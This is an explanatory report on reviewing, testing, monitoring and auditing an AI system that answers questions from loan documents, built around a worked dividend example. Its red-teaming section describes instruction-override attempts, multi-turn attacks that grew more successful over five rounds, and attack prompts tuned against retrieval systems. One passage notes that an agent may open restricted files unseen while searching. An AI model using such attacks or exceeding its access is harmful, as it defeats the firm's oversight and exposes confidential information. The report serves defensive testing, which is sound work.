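- the user's question, its date and the intended use
- the full answer, with each claim linked to its source
- the retrieved passages with enough surrounding text to show conditions and exceptions
- a list of every version and amendment, including those that the search didn't return
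- the checks that failed, with the reason for each
- a short justification in a fixed format

The reviewer's own permissions still apply. If the missing amendment is confidential, the case should skip the first reviewer and go straight to compliance.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, tested a format for the justification that borrows from legal and military writing. The model commits to an answer, states the specific facts behind it, explains how the evidence supports it, then restates the conclusion. For the loan question, that could read:

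The company can't pay a dividend this year unless the lenders agree to another change. Section 7.2 permits dividends while debt is below 3.5 times earnings, but the first amendment suspends that section until the end of next year, so the debt limit doesn't matter yet.

The team compared this format with six other prompting methods, using 1,618 yes-or-no questions from law, medicine and finance and four open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The format averaged 83.9% accuracy, compared with 80.9% when the models gave only an answer and 78.6% when they reasoned step by step before answering. On the hardest task, about hearsay evidence, the format reached only 54.5%.

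Those figures measure the models' accuracy, not whether the format helps a reviewer. Qian and colleagues expect the layout to make errors easier to find, but they haven't tested it with expert reviewers, and they warn that a well-structured justification may make a wrong answer more convincing. Their quality scores mostly measure form, such as whether the text contains phrases like "based on". The loan system's format should therefore have one more line for what remains uncertain, such as "No second amendment in the collection; not confirmed with the lenders", so that the reviewer has something to check.

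### From a flag to a correction

Suppose the company has announced the suspension, so analysts may now see the amendment. At 10:00, an analyst writing an investment memo asks whether the company can pay a dividend this year. The search returns section 7.2 but not the amendment, because the colleague who added the amendment didn't record which clause it changes. The system drafts "Yes, under section 7.2."

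The draft passes the claim check because section 7.2 supports it, but it fails the version check because the system retrieved nothing from an amendment that is in force. The system holds the draft and notifies the analyst that a person is confirming the current terms.

The first reviewer opens the case at 10:20, reads the amendment and finds the suspension. The amendment says "until the end of the next year", and the company's financial year ends in June, so the reviewer asks the loan lawyer which year it means. At 11:30 the lawyer confirms it is the calendar year. The reviewer rejects the draft and sends a corrected answer that cites both documents. In the case record, the reviewer gives the cause as "amendment not retrieved", which is more useful than "wrong answer" because it shows who has to fix the problem.

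The lawyer then adds the missing link to section 7.2. An engineer looks for the same gap elsewhere and finds 14 other amendments with no clause recorded. The firm fills those in and changes the admission form so that nobody can add an amendment without naming the clauses it affects. If the firm had corrected only the one answer, analysts asking about the other amended contracts could have received the same kind of error.

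The risk policy doesn't need to change, because the draft broke no rule about advice or confidentiality. If the guardrail had blocked the question for containing "dividend this year", the person responsible for the policy would add the question as an example of acceptable content. Reviewers can propose such changes, but they shouldn't edit the rules themselves after a single case, because a small exception for one analyst can let through many questions the reviewer hasn't thought of.

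The reviewer's last task is to search for past answers that relied on section 7.2. The version check started only a month ago. Three weeks before that, the system told another analyst that the company could pay the dividend, and that answer also needs a correction.

### How a poor guardrail uses up review time

Reviewers spend at least as long on a guardrail's false alarms as on its correct flags. The next table applies a review time of three minutes per case to the earlier example of 10,000 questions, 100 of which break the rules.

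| Guardrail model and prompt | Flags | Review time | Violations caught | Review time per violation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, default | 42 | about 2 hours | 22 | 6 minutes |
| Llama Guard 3, expanded | about 540 | about 27 hours | 23 | 70 minutes |
| ShieldGemma, expanded | about 3,280 | about 164 hours | 35 | 4.7 hours |

ShieldGemma catches 13 more violations than Llama Guard 3 with its default prompt, but each extra one costs more than 12 hours of review.

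If the firm has 20 hours of review time for those 10,000 questions, reviewers can examine 400 cases. With Llama Guard 3's default prompt, they can examine all 42 flagged questions and have 18 hours left. With ShieldGemma, they can examine about 12% of the flagged questions. If they take these in random order, they will confirm about four of the 35 violations. Nearly all of the 2,880 questions left in the queue will be acceptable.

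The unreviewed violations do no harm as long as the system keeps blocking them. But with so many employees waiting for ordinary answers, the firm would probably press reviewers to clear the queue. Clearing it in 20 hours would leave them 22 seconds per case, too little time to open an amendment. A guardrail that flags more violations could therefore end up letting more of them through.

Three minutes may also be too short for reviewing a contract. At 15 minutes a case, 42 flags take 10.5 hours and 3,280 take 820 hours. Other reviews add to the workload. If 300 answers need approval before use and the firm samples 100 others, those reviews take another 20 hours at three minutes each.

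Random sampling is a weak way to find rare violations. Llama Guard 3 with its default prompt misses 78 violations, about 0.8% of the 9,958 questions it doesn't flag. A random sample of 100 of those questions has a 46% chance of containing no violations. The firm could therefore take most of its sample from answers where a mistake would be expensive, such as those about payments and defaults, and keep a smaller random sample to estimate how many violations the guardrail misses overall.

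Reducing false alarms is usually worth doing before hiring more reviewers. In the invented example from earlier, a fast classifier combined with a slower reasoning model flagged about 136 questions and caught 86 violations. Reviewing those flags would take just under seven hours.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

These calculations assume that a reviewer who opens a case decides it correctly. Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, makes that less certain. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research that distinguishes two kinds of error caused by this bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving the incorrect answer "Yes, under section 7.2." In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. A long list of failed checks could encourage errors of omission, since a reviewer may assume that anything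 not listed is fine.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favorable view of AI. The task was ordinary data labeling, so the result may not carry over to a lawyer with a professional reputation at stake. Still, it suggests that reviewers will be biased toward approval if approving takes one click and rejecting requires a form. The firm could ask for a one-sentence explanation for either choice.

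Professionals may be less prone to automation bias in their own work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that didn't find it used experts on tasks that fit their jobs. Where experts did show the bias on familiar tasks, the evidence was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check carefully. This is encouraging for a loan lawyer, but less so for an expert reviewer with only 22 seconds per case.

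Medical studies have tested professionals more directly, with mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, which compared doctors using conventional resources with doctors using AI for a first or second opinion. Both ways of using AI improved diagnosis, but the doctors working with AI didn't clearly do better than the AI alone. A study by Umerenkov and colleagues found that a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

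According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations and citations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is much easier than doing the task unaided. A link that opens section 7.2 of the contract next to the claim should meet that condition. A page of fluent reasoning about the contract probably wouldn't, because checking it still means reading the contract.

People also rely less on wrong advice when they have to decide before seeing it. For high-consequence answers, the review screen could first show only the question, the documents and the list of amendments. The reviewer would record "yes", "no" or "unclear", and only then see the draft and its justification. This takes longer, so it makes little sense for definitions or for stating a limit. It suits the dividend question well, because the answer is short and a wrong one would have serious consequences.

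Review can even make answers worse, because reviewers sometimes change correct answers to wrong ones. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct drafts that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only when:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

As a system becomes more accurate, reviewers have to be more careful to improve on it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and a reviewer corrects 60% of those. If the reviewer also introduces errors into 2% of the 950 correct drafts, 39 answers end up wrong. At 4%, the total is 58, which is worse than no review. If only 10 of the 1,000 drafts are wrong, the same reviewer does more harm than good by introducing errors into just seven correct drafts.

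The firm can measure c and f by adding test cases to the queue, some with planted errors and some correct. Reviewers should know that the queue contains tests but not which cases they are, and the system must never send the planted errors to a user. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%, which is precise enough to show whether review is working at all.

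The Financial Stability Board's draft also recommends tracking how often people override the system, and investigating both constant approval ("rubber-stamping") and constant rejection. If 98% of drafts are correct, a good reviewer will approve about 98% of them, so a high approval rate proves little by itself and is most informative alongside results on the planted cases. The draft suggests rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions, which in practice means not judging them mainly on how many cases they close.

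A reviewer who reads only the system's drafts may slowly become less skilled at reading contracts. Having reviewers answer a few questions each month from the documents alone would maintain that skill and show whether they could still do the work if the system were switched off.

### The dispute over human review

Some financial officials doubt that reviewing individual outputs is an adequate safeguard. Alexander (May 2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered it more important to keep someone accountable for the whole process.

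Banks and insurers had raised a similar concern in late 2025, when they said that agentic AI was challenging the idea of a "human in the loop", according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around a system's outcomes. Firms have an interest in saying this because review is expensive, but the problem is real for a system that runs dozens of searches before it answers. Someone who approves the final text may never learn that the model opened a restricted file while searching.

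In *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, The Asian Banker interprets the board's June draft as a response to the limits of human review at scale. The draft does allow AI to monitor other AI and alert people to problems, but it leaves people accountable for the result.

Accountability for the whole process also has gaps. The UK's senior managers regime makes named executives responsible for parts of a firm's business, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that it doesn't fully deal with AI tools that replace human decisions instead of assisting them. An executive can accept responsibility for the loan system without knowing that it is missing amendments. Someone has to check the system's actual answers for the executive to find out.

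Financial regulators still see a need for human review of AI output. The FCA concluded from its pilot projects with language models that checking the models' outputs takes both human judgment and automated tools, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to make sure bankers adequately oversee work handed to AI, including repetitive back-office tasks.

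The Financial Stability Board asked for more oversight in its final guidance on October 15, 2026. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more closely. The board also dropped a suggestion from its June draft that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", explaining that agents don't reason like people and "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

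The two positions are closer than they appear. The October guidance calls for approval only at the points where firms decide it matters, as in the four tiers, and the doubts are strongest about having a person approve every output. Human review may also remain useful as models improve, because a person can obtain information that isn't in the system. For example, a loan lawyer can call the bank that administers the loan and ask whether it has signed another amendment.

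It is uncertain how long this balance will last. The FCA's Mills Review predicts that people will gradually move from doing tasks themselves to setting boundaries and overseeing outcomes, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. Speakers at a Bloomberg event in 2026 emphasized keeping a person involved, but Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, asks how long that will continue. The measurements of c and f are a better guide for a firm than either view. If reviewers stop improving a certain kind of answer, the firm can move that kind to the sampled tier and use the reviewers' time elsewhere.

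### Complaints, incidents and corrections

Some wrong answers will reach users anyway. The Association of Banks in Singapore lists inadequate feedback and recourse among the main risks of generative AI in banks, meaning that people harmed by an output cannot report it and the system's owners face no consequences. The Financial Stability Board's draft gives a customer's appeal against an AI-assisted loan denial as an example of redress.

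For the loan system, a "report a problem" button next to each answer could open a case with the question, answer and sources attached. Clients don't see that screen, so any message to them that relies on the system needs to name a contact who can open a case for them. Someone other than the person who approved the answer should handle the complaint. The firm should tell the person who complained what it decided, or people will soon stop reporting problems.

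The urgency depends on what has happened since the answer went out:

| Event | First action | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer that nobody has used | Correct it and look for similar errors | The user and the document's owner |
| A wrong answer that someone used in a decision or a client message | Stop further use and find out who received it | Everyone who relied on it, their managers and compliance |
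| A fault that may affect many answers | Switch to search-only mode or stop the system | All recent users, compliance and the engineer on call |
| A possible disclosure of MNPI | Block access and preserve the records | Compliance first, which decides whom else to tell |

Three weeks before the version check began, the loan system gave a wrong answer to another analyst, who used it in a memo. The portfolio manager then bought shares partly because of the expected dividend. The firm has to notify both of them, because the analyst received the answer but the manager acted on it. A vague message that "an issue has been identified" wouldn't tell them what to do. The notice could instead read:

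> On March 3, you received an answer from the loan-document system that this company could pay a dividend this year. That was wrong because an amendment suspends dividends until the end of next year. Please stop using the answer, and tell compliance by 5 p.m. today where you used it and whether you sent it to anyone outside the firm.

The portfolio manager, not the system, decides whether to keep the shares. If a client received the memo, compliance and the firm's lawyers decide what to tell the client, whether to offer compensation and whether to inform a regulator. Duties to disclose, compensate and report differ between countries, so the firm should list them in its procedure before an incident happens.

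A disclosure of material nonpublic information calls for a different kind of notice, because a correction that repeated the information would spread it further. Compliance should contact the recipients individually, tell them not to trade on the information or pass it on, and record who has it. The firm may have to restrict the recipients' trading in the affected company's securities until the information becomes public.

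Errors that a reviewer catches in time are worth recording too. The Financial Stability Board's draft encourages firms to share incidents and near misses through secure industry groups. The investment firm could report, without naming the borrower, that its software accepted amendments but didn't record which clauses they changed. Another firm with the same problem could then fix it before an analyst receives a wrong answer.

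Before closing the dividend case, the firm should ask the original question again and ask similar questions about the 14 other contracts. If any answer still omits the relevant amendment, the case stays open and those contracts stay in search-only mode.

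## Testing the whole system before release

Testing the whole system could have revealed the missing link between section 7.2 and its amendment before any analyst got a wrong answer. Testing the parts separately probably wouldn't have, because the base model and the claim check both worked correctly on the one clause they received.

Parts can also behave differently once they are connected. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, five guardrail models judged 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one. Llama Guard 4 changed 24% of its verdicts. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable model when checking questions but the least stable when checking answers. A firm therefore has to test a guardrail with exactly the input it will receive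 in the finished system. This test is inexpensive because counting changed verdicts doesn't require expert labels.

Errors can also enter before the first check. *FinCriticalED* (2025), a benchmark of how well software reads scanned financial documents, includes a case where 21,429,000 was read as 21,829,000. Every later check would compare the answer with the wrong figure and approve it.

### A test plan

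The next table gives a test plan for the loan system. The thresholds are examples, and a firm should set its own based on how much harm each failure could do. The last column gives the conclusion a pass supports with 95% confidence.

| Test | Cases | Measure | Threshold | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 600 real questions from analysts | Accuracy, and acceptable questions blocked | As accurate as analysts working without the system; at most 10 blocked | Fewer than 3% wrongly blocked |
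| Unanswerable questions | 200 questions whose documents testers have removed | Questions answered anyway | At most 4 | Fewer than 5% answered |
| Outdated or conflicting documents | 300 questions whose answer an amendment changes | Answers based on superseded text | At most 1 | Fewer than 2% outdated |
| Policy violations | 300 forbidden requests across all categories | Requests missed | At most 20 | More than 90% caught |
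| Users without permission | 3,000 automated requests | Restricted passages that reach the model | None | Fewer than 0.1% exposed |
| Multi-turn attempts | 300 conversations with testers | Conversations that end in a violation | None disclose MNPI; at most 7 end in another violation | Fewer than 1% disclose MNPI |

The permission test can be much larger than the others because software can automatically compare the retrieved passages with the permission list. It should cover the retrieved passages as well as the answer, because a confidential memo that reached the model but didn't appear in one answer might appear in the next.

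The firm shouldn't average the rows into one score. Good accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't compensate for disclosing a merger.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent. The probability that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

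p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Zero failures in 300 tests therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. Supporting a claim that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

In the Bloomberg data, three of the eight guardrail setups flagged none of the 649 ordinary business questions. Gehrmann and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.0% for these setups, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 3/649, or 0.46%. A guardrail with that result could still block up to about 46 of every 10,000 acceptable questions.

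The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 with one failed test, 6.3 with two and 9.2 with four.

Requiring zero failures can also lead to rejecting a good system. A system that fails 0.2% of the time has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 300 tests. Allowing up to four failures in 1,000 tests supports the same failure-rate limit of about 1%, and the same system would pass about 95% of the time. For less serious errors, a larger test that tolerates a few failures is usually better.

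The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question about one contract reveal little about other contracts. Repeating the test also makes a lucky pass more likely. A system that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, but if the team tries five new sets of 300 questions without improving the system, the chance of passing at least one set rises to 22%. The test report should therefore include the failed attempts.

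### Missing, damaged and outdated documents

Standard accuracy tests give a model good documents and a clear question. *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) describes FailSafeQA, a benchmark that removes these advantages. It contains 220 cases based on US companies' annual reports. Each question also appears with spelling mistakes, as an incomplete phrase, and in the words of someone who doesn't know the financial terms. Each report also appears with simulated scanning errors. In two other versions, the model receives an irrelevant report or no report, and should decline to answer.

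Kamble and colleagues tested 24 models for robustness and context grounding. Robustness is the share of cases where the model gives an acceptable answer to every version of the case that it should answer. Context grounding is how often it acceptably declines to answer when the report is irrelevant or missing. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most robust, at 90%, but it invented information in 41% of the cases where it should have declined. Palmyra-Fin-128k-Instruct had the best grounding, at 80%, and 83% robustness. Kamble and colleagues work for Writer, which makes Palmyra-Fin, so its lead deserves some caution.

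Almost all the models did worse with no report than with an irrelevant one. Testers should therefore test for failed uploads and empty search results as well as wrong documents. The models were also more likely to invent details when asked to write something, such as a blog post, than when asked a question. If the loan system will also draft memos, drafting needs its own test.

*FinTrust* (2025) applied the same 1-to-6 grading method to eight somewhat newer models, which scored 5.6 to 5.9 on answerable questions but only 3.1 to 4.5 on unanswerable ones. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, from 5.8 to 3.1. These averages are hard to use for a release decision. A response that scores 4 or more is acceptable, but an average of 4 could come from a model that always declines adequately or from one that declines perfectly 60% of the time and invents an answer the other 40%. Kamble and colleagues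 avoid this problem by counting acceptable responses instead of averaging the grades.

Tests of outdated documents need questions that a model can't answer by guessing. For *FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark of recent financial knowledge, reviewers check whether prior knowledge, a fixed calendar or a long-term trend would be enough to infer the answer without the new information. They also tie phrases such as "this year" to an explicit date. "Can the company pay a dividend this year?" is a weak test by these standards, because a guess has an even chance of being right. It is better to give a date and ask which provision applies and when it ends. Testers can then ask the same question about a date before the amendment, when the answer should be different.

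Testers should also run each question with and without retrieval. On *FinExam-10K* (2026), a set of 10,198 questions based on professional exams for financial analysts and risk managers, two retrieval methods corrected many of the models' errors but did comparable harm by turning right answers wrong. An average score would largely hide this, so the test report should list every question whose answer changed from right to wrong.

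### Red-teaming with domain experts

Prepared questions cover only the failures that someone has thought of. Red-teaming looks for others. A security specialist may know how to hide an instruction in a document, while a former trader knows how to request inside information without appearing to. The following procedure draws on the four Bloomberg events, which tested complete systems:

1. Train every participant on the risk policy and on ways to attack a system.
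2. Assign categories to participants. In the Bloomberg events, 1,687 inputs counted as attempts to override the system's instructions, but only 10 counted as discrimination and 46 as offensive language. The organizers hadn't targeted those two categories, and participants were reluctant to try them.
3. Give participants accounts with different permissions, and let them continue a conversation after a refusal.
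4. Have three trained people who didn't run the attack label each result without seeing one another's labels. A majority decides, and the policy's owner reviews the disagreements.
5. Find the cause of each failure, fix it, and add the attack and several variations to a set of regression tests, which the firm runs again after every relevant change.

Gehrmann and colleagues recommend reusing red-team data this way and also suggest using it to improve guardrails. The same examples can't serve both purposes, so some variations should stay out of training.

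Long conversations need testing because a system that refuses the first request may comply later. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes tests in which one language model attacked nine open models over as many as five rounds. Harmful disclosures became more common and more serious as the rounds went on. For one model, the attack success rate rose from 53% after one message to 96% after five. Those rates are probably much higher than a firm would see, because the models had no guardrails around them and their instructions told them to explain financial crime frankly. The increase is more useful than the rates themselves, since a single-message test would have missed it.

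Published attack prompts are a poor test of a complete RAG system. An and colleagues used two automated methods that add text to a harmful question until a model answers it. Both worked well against Llama-3-8B without retrieval. Most of the same prompts failed when the team sent them through a RAG system, regardless of how many documents the retriever returned.

The researchers then developed new attack prompts against the RAG system itself, using a fixed set of documents retrieved for the original question. These prompts worked better, but the text they added also became part of the search. In use, the retriever could therefore return different documents from those used to design the attack, and the success rate fell. The drop was smaller for a less safe Mistral model.

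A low success rate for borrowed prompts is weak evidence that a RAG system is safe, because the prompts may suit a different input. An attack that fails today might also work after the collection changes, so testers should use the real collection and repeat a sample of attacks when its contents change substantially.

### Validating an automatic judge

Experts can't read every answer from thousands of tests, so firms often use another language model to grade them. Before relying on this judge, the firm should compare its grades with those of experts. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share p of all the answers, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the true accuracy as:

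θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and it accepts 60% of the system's responses to unanswerable questions. The estimated true accuracy is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1), or 50%. This judge overstates the system's accuracy when true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when true accuracy is above 75%.

The judge's error rates are also estimates. If they came from experts grading 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the 95% confidence interval in this example would run from about 41% to 59%, even with unlimited test questions. Lee and colleagues give a case where about 200 graded examples produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but that interval is narrow partly because the estimated accuracy is zero and the interval can't extend any lower. Lee and colleagues suggest grading about ten answers of each kind first,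 then grading more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

Automatic judges are least useful for rare failures because most of their flags can be false alarms, as with guardrails. For disclosures and other serious failures, experts should read every flagged answer and a sample of the rest.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that an LLM judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades, and that correcting for those errors becomes unstable when experts have graded few examples. The firm therefore needs new expert grades when it changes the base model, even if the judge stays the same.

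The judge's instructions can also distort its results. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that giving a judge mostly examples of accepted answers raised a system's measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one test. Giving it mostly rejected examples had no comparable effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, although the judge still made mistakes on individual answers. The paper recommends repeating the grading with at least four different sets of examples and reporting the average and the spread.

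A judge model usually works better when it doesn't have to find the answer itself. Kamble and colleagues gave theirs the reference answer and the supporting passages, which a firm can do for any prepared question. But *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making* (Bechmann and Albrechtsen, 2026) treats a judge model only as a supplement to other checks, because two language models can share weaknesses.

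### How drug manufacturers validate a process that varies

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Drug manufacturers already deal with this kind of variation in visual inspection, where people check products such as vials for defects and don't always reject the same ones. Manufacturers can send vials with known defects through inspection several times and measure how often inspectors reject each one. *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* (Köllisch and O'Connell, 2026) explains that similar statistical methods can work for AI systems whose output varies.

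For the loan system, testers could ask each high-consequence question ten times. If the system gets a question wrong 10% of the time, it has a 90% chance of passing one attempt but a 35% chance of passing all ten. The repetitions measure consistency on that one question, so they don't count as ten independent questions in the 3/n formula.

PIC/S's *Annex 22*, draft guidance from an international group of medicines inspectorates, sets out a detailed procedure for testing AI. It dates from July 2025, and Köllisch still described it as a draft in September 2026. It excludes language models from critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses, it makes a qualified person responsible for checking that the output is suitable, and firms may consider the annex's principles where they apply.

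Several of those principles would suit a bank or investment firm:

- An expert in the work describes the intended use and the full range of inputs, including rare ones, before testing starts.
- The firm approves the measures and thresholds in advance, so that nobody can lower them after seeing the results.
- The system performs at least as well as the process it replaces.
- The people who develop the system never have access to the test data, and the firm records when and how often it uses that data.
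- Several experts or another reliable method verify the labels. The draft discourages test data written by generative AI.
- The firm investigates and justifies any failure to meet a threshold and any test data that it leaves out.

Few firms know how often their own staff make mistakes, so they need to measure this before comparing the system with the old process. The investment firm could have analysts answer a sample of the 600 ordinary questions using only the documents, and have a lawyer check the answers. Bechmann and Albrechtsen apply the same standard to missed quality problems, which should be no more common than before. The system could match the analysts on overall accuracy and still miss more amendments, so the firm should compare serious errors separately.

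The rule against generated test data is stricter than current practice in AI research. For example, language models generated most of the test questions for FinGuard and ExpGuard. A firm with few known violations may still need some generated examples, but it should report results for those separately from results for questions people wrote.

### Changes that require retesting

PIC/S asks firms to assess every change to the model, the system or the surrounding process, and to justify any decision not to retest. Köllisch and O'Connell list reasons to create and approve a new version: changes to the model, to the way software adds and prepares documents, and to the conversion of text into vectors. Changes to prompts should be on the list too, since a longer prompt alone made ShieldGemma flag a third of ordinary questions.

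| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Base model, including a vendor's update | Everything, with new expert grades for the automatic judge |
| Instruction to the base model | Ordinary, unanswerable and outdated-document questions, policy violations and multi-turn attempts |
| Guardrail model, its prompt or its threshold | Ordinary questions, policy violations and multi-turn attempts |
| Retriever, chunk size or vectors | Everything except the guardrail's checks on questions alone |
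| New type or source of document | Questions about those documents, permissions, and a sample of attacks |
| Permission rules or user roles | All permission tests |
| Risk policy | Policy violations and ordinary questions, after experts update the labels |
| Automatic judge or its prompt | Comparison with expert grades, before anyone compares new scores with old ones |

Several changes released together need a test together, because two changes that are harmless alone may interact.

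A vendor may update a rented model without changing its name, so the contract should let the firm stay on a fixed version long enough to test the next one. Published studies can't replace this testing, even in medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications and found that, by mid-2026, studies were appearing about 18 months after the release of the newest model they named. Half of the randomized trials that named a model didn't specify its version well enough to identify it. Only 0.7% of publications on safety guardrails used a randomized, controlled or prospective design.

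The document collection changes too often to run a full test after every change. For a routine addition, software can check that the record has its dates, permissions and links, then run the regression tests for that borrower. The person who adds an amendment can also write one test question whose answer the amendment changes. If the system still gives the old answer, the amendment shouldn't go live until someone finds out why.

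## Audit records, monitoring and examination by regulators

Before release, the firm tests the system on prepared cases. Once people rely on the system, the firm also has to explain particular answers, sometimes months later, and notice when the system gets worse. Both tasks depend on the audit record, which stores what a user asked, what the system retrieved, checked and answered, and what people decided. A record is good enough if someone who wasn't involved can reconstruct the case from it.

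### Reconstructing the dividend answer

Suppose that in September an auditor reviews the March 3 case to find out why the loan system missed the amendment and gave an analyst the answer that the company could pay a dividend. The table shows a usable record, with invented entries.

| Item | Entry | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| User and permissions | Credit analyst, allowed to read all of this borrower's loan documents on March 3 | The permission filter didn't hide the amendment |
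| Question | "Can the company pay a dividend this year?", 14:02, for early research | What "this year" meant, and how much review the answer needed |
| Document versions | Original agreement and first amendment, both in the collection; the amendment's "clause changed" field was blank | The firm had the amendment but hadn't linked it to section 7.2 |
| Passages | Five sent to the model, with section 7.2 first; the amendment ranked ninth | The model never received the amendment |
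| Model and instruction | Exact version of each, with the model's settings | Whether a later change could explain a different answer |
| Guardrails | Policy violation score 0.04, threshold 0.50; claim check 0.93, minimum 0.80; no version check installed | Every check that existed worked as designed |
| Answer | "Yes, under section 7.2" | The exact words the analyst received |
| Review | Sent without review at 14:03; approved for a memo at 15:10 on March 4, after 50 seconds | The reviewer opened only section 7.2 |
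| Later use | Copied into an investment memo on March 4 | Who needs a correction |

A wrong "yes" could mean that the firm never received the amendment, the permission filter removed it, the retriever ranked it too low, or the model received it but did not use it. Different people are responsible for each cause, and each needs a different fix. Here the amendment ranked ninth and the software sent only five passages, so the fault lies with the search and with a blank field that, if filled in, would have made the software fetch both documents together. The auditor would also question a 50-second approval. If the firm had kept only the question and the answer, the auditor could confirm that the answer was wrong but could not determine why.

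The record should contain scores and thresholds, not just "passed". If the firm later raises the threshold for the claim check from 0.80 to 0.95, it can search for past answers that would now fail, including this one. The record should also list some passages that the retriever found but didn't send, so that the auditor can tell whether a document was ranked too low or was missing.

The audit record for an agentic system needs to list, in order, every search the system ran, file it opened and tool it used, because the final answer may not show them.

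Someone who made a mistake may want to edit the record, so changes have to be detectable. A common method gives each record a hash, a short code that software calculates from the record's contents and from the previous record's hash:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Changing the March 3 entry changes its hash and every later one. A person who controls the whole log could still recalculate them all, so the firm should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the team, such as internal audit.

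### Why running the question again may not reproduce the answer

If the auditor asks the system the same question in September, the answer will probably be "no", because by then the collection has the missing link and the version check is running. The analyst's permissions, the instruction and the thresholds may also have changed, and the vendor may have replaced the model.

An unchanged system can give different answers to the same question. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness in a model's word choice, but not always all. Computers round the results of calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order may depend on which other requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and one different word can change the rest of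 the text.

A rerun is more useful for finding causes than for proving what happened. Using r = G(i, D, q), the auditor can keep the stored instruction i, documents D and question q, and run the same version of the model G 20 times. If every run gives "yes", the model's chance of answering "yes" from those passages is probably above 86%. The auditor can then add the missing amendment to D and run the model another 20 times. If the answers change to "no", the amendment's absence explains the error. If some are still "yes", fixing the search won't be enough to prevent the error.

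This works only while the firm can still use the old model, which is another reason for a contract that keeps fixed versions available. Asking the model in September why it answered "yes" in March is not a substitute, because it has no memory of the event and would write a new, possibly convincing explanation.

### How long to keep records, and who may read them

Finance has recordkeeping rules that predate AI. Panelists at a July event covered in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) said that FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, have no retention rules specifically for AI. They said existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. A technology vendor assembled the panel and may benefit from firms' worries about their records, but the legal point doesn't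 depend on the vendor. PYMNTS also reports that enforcement has begun without new AI rules.

SEC rules require brokers to keep business communications for at least three years and investment advisers to keep most required records for at least five. It's unclear under these rules whether every AI draft is a required record. An answer that supports a recommendation or goes into a client's letter is much more likely to count as one than a definition that nobody used. The firm can base how long it keeps an answer on how the answer is used, but it can't always predict that use. The March 3 answer, for example, began as early research. It's safer to keep all answers for the longest period that could apply, unless privacy law requires otherwise.

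The difficulty in keeping audit records is that they can contain sensitive information. A hospital's log could have patients' names and diagnoses in the questions, and a bank's log could have undisclosed deals in the retrieved passages. One log may therefore be more sensitive than any single document in the collection. Storage is rarely a problem, since 10,000 questions take up half a gigabyte even at a generous 50 kilobytes per record.

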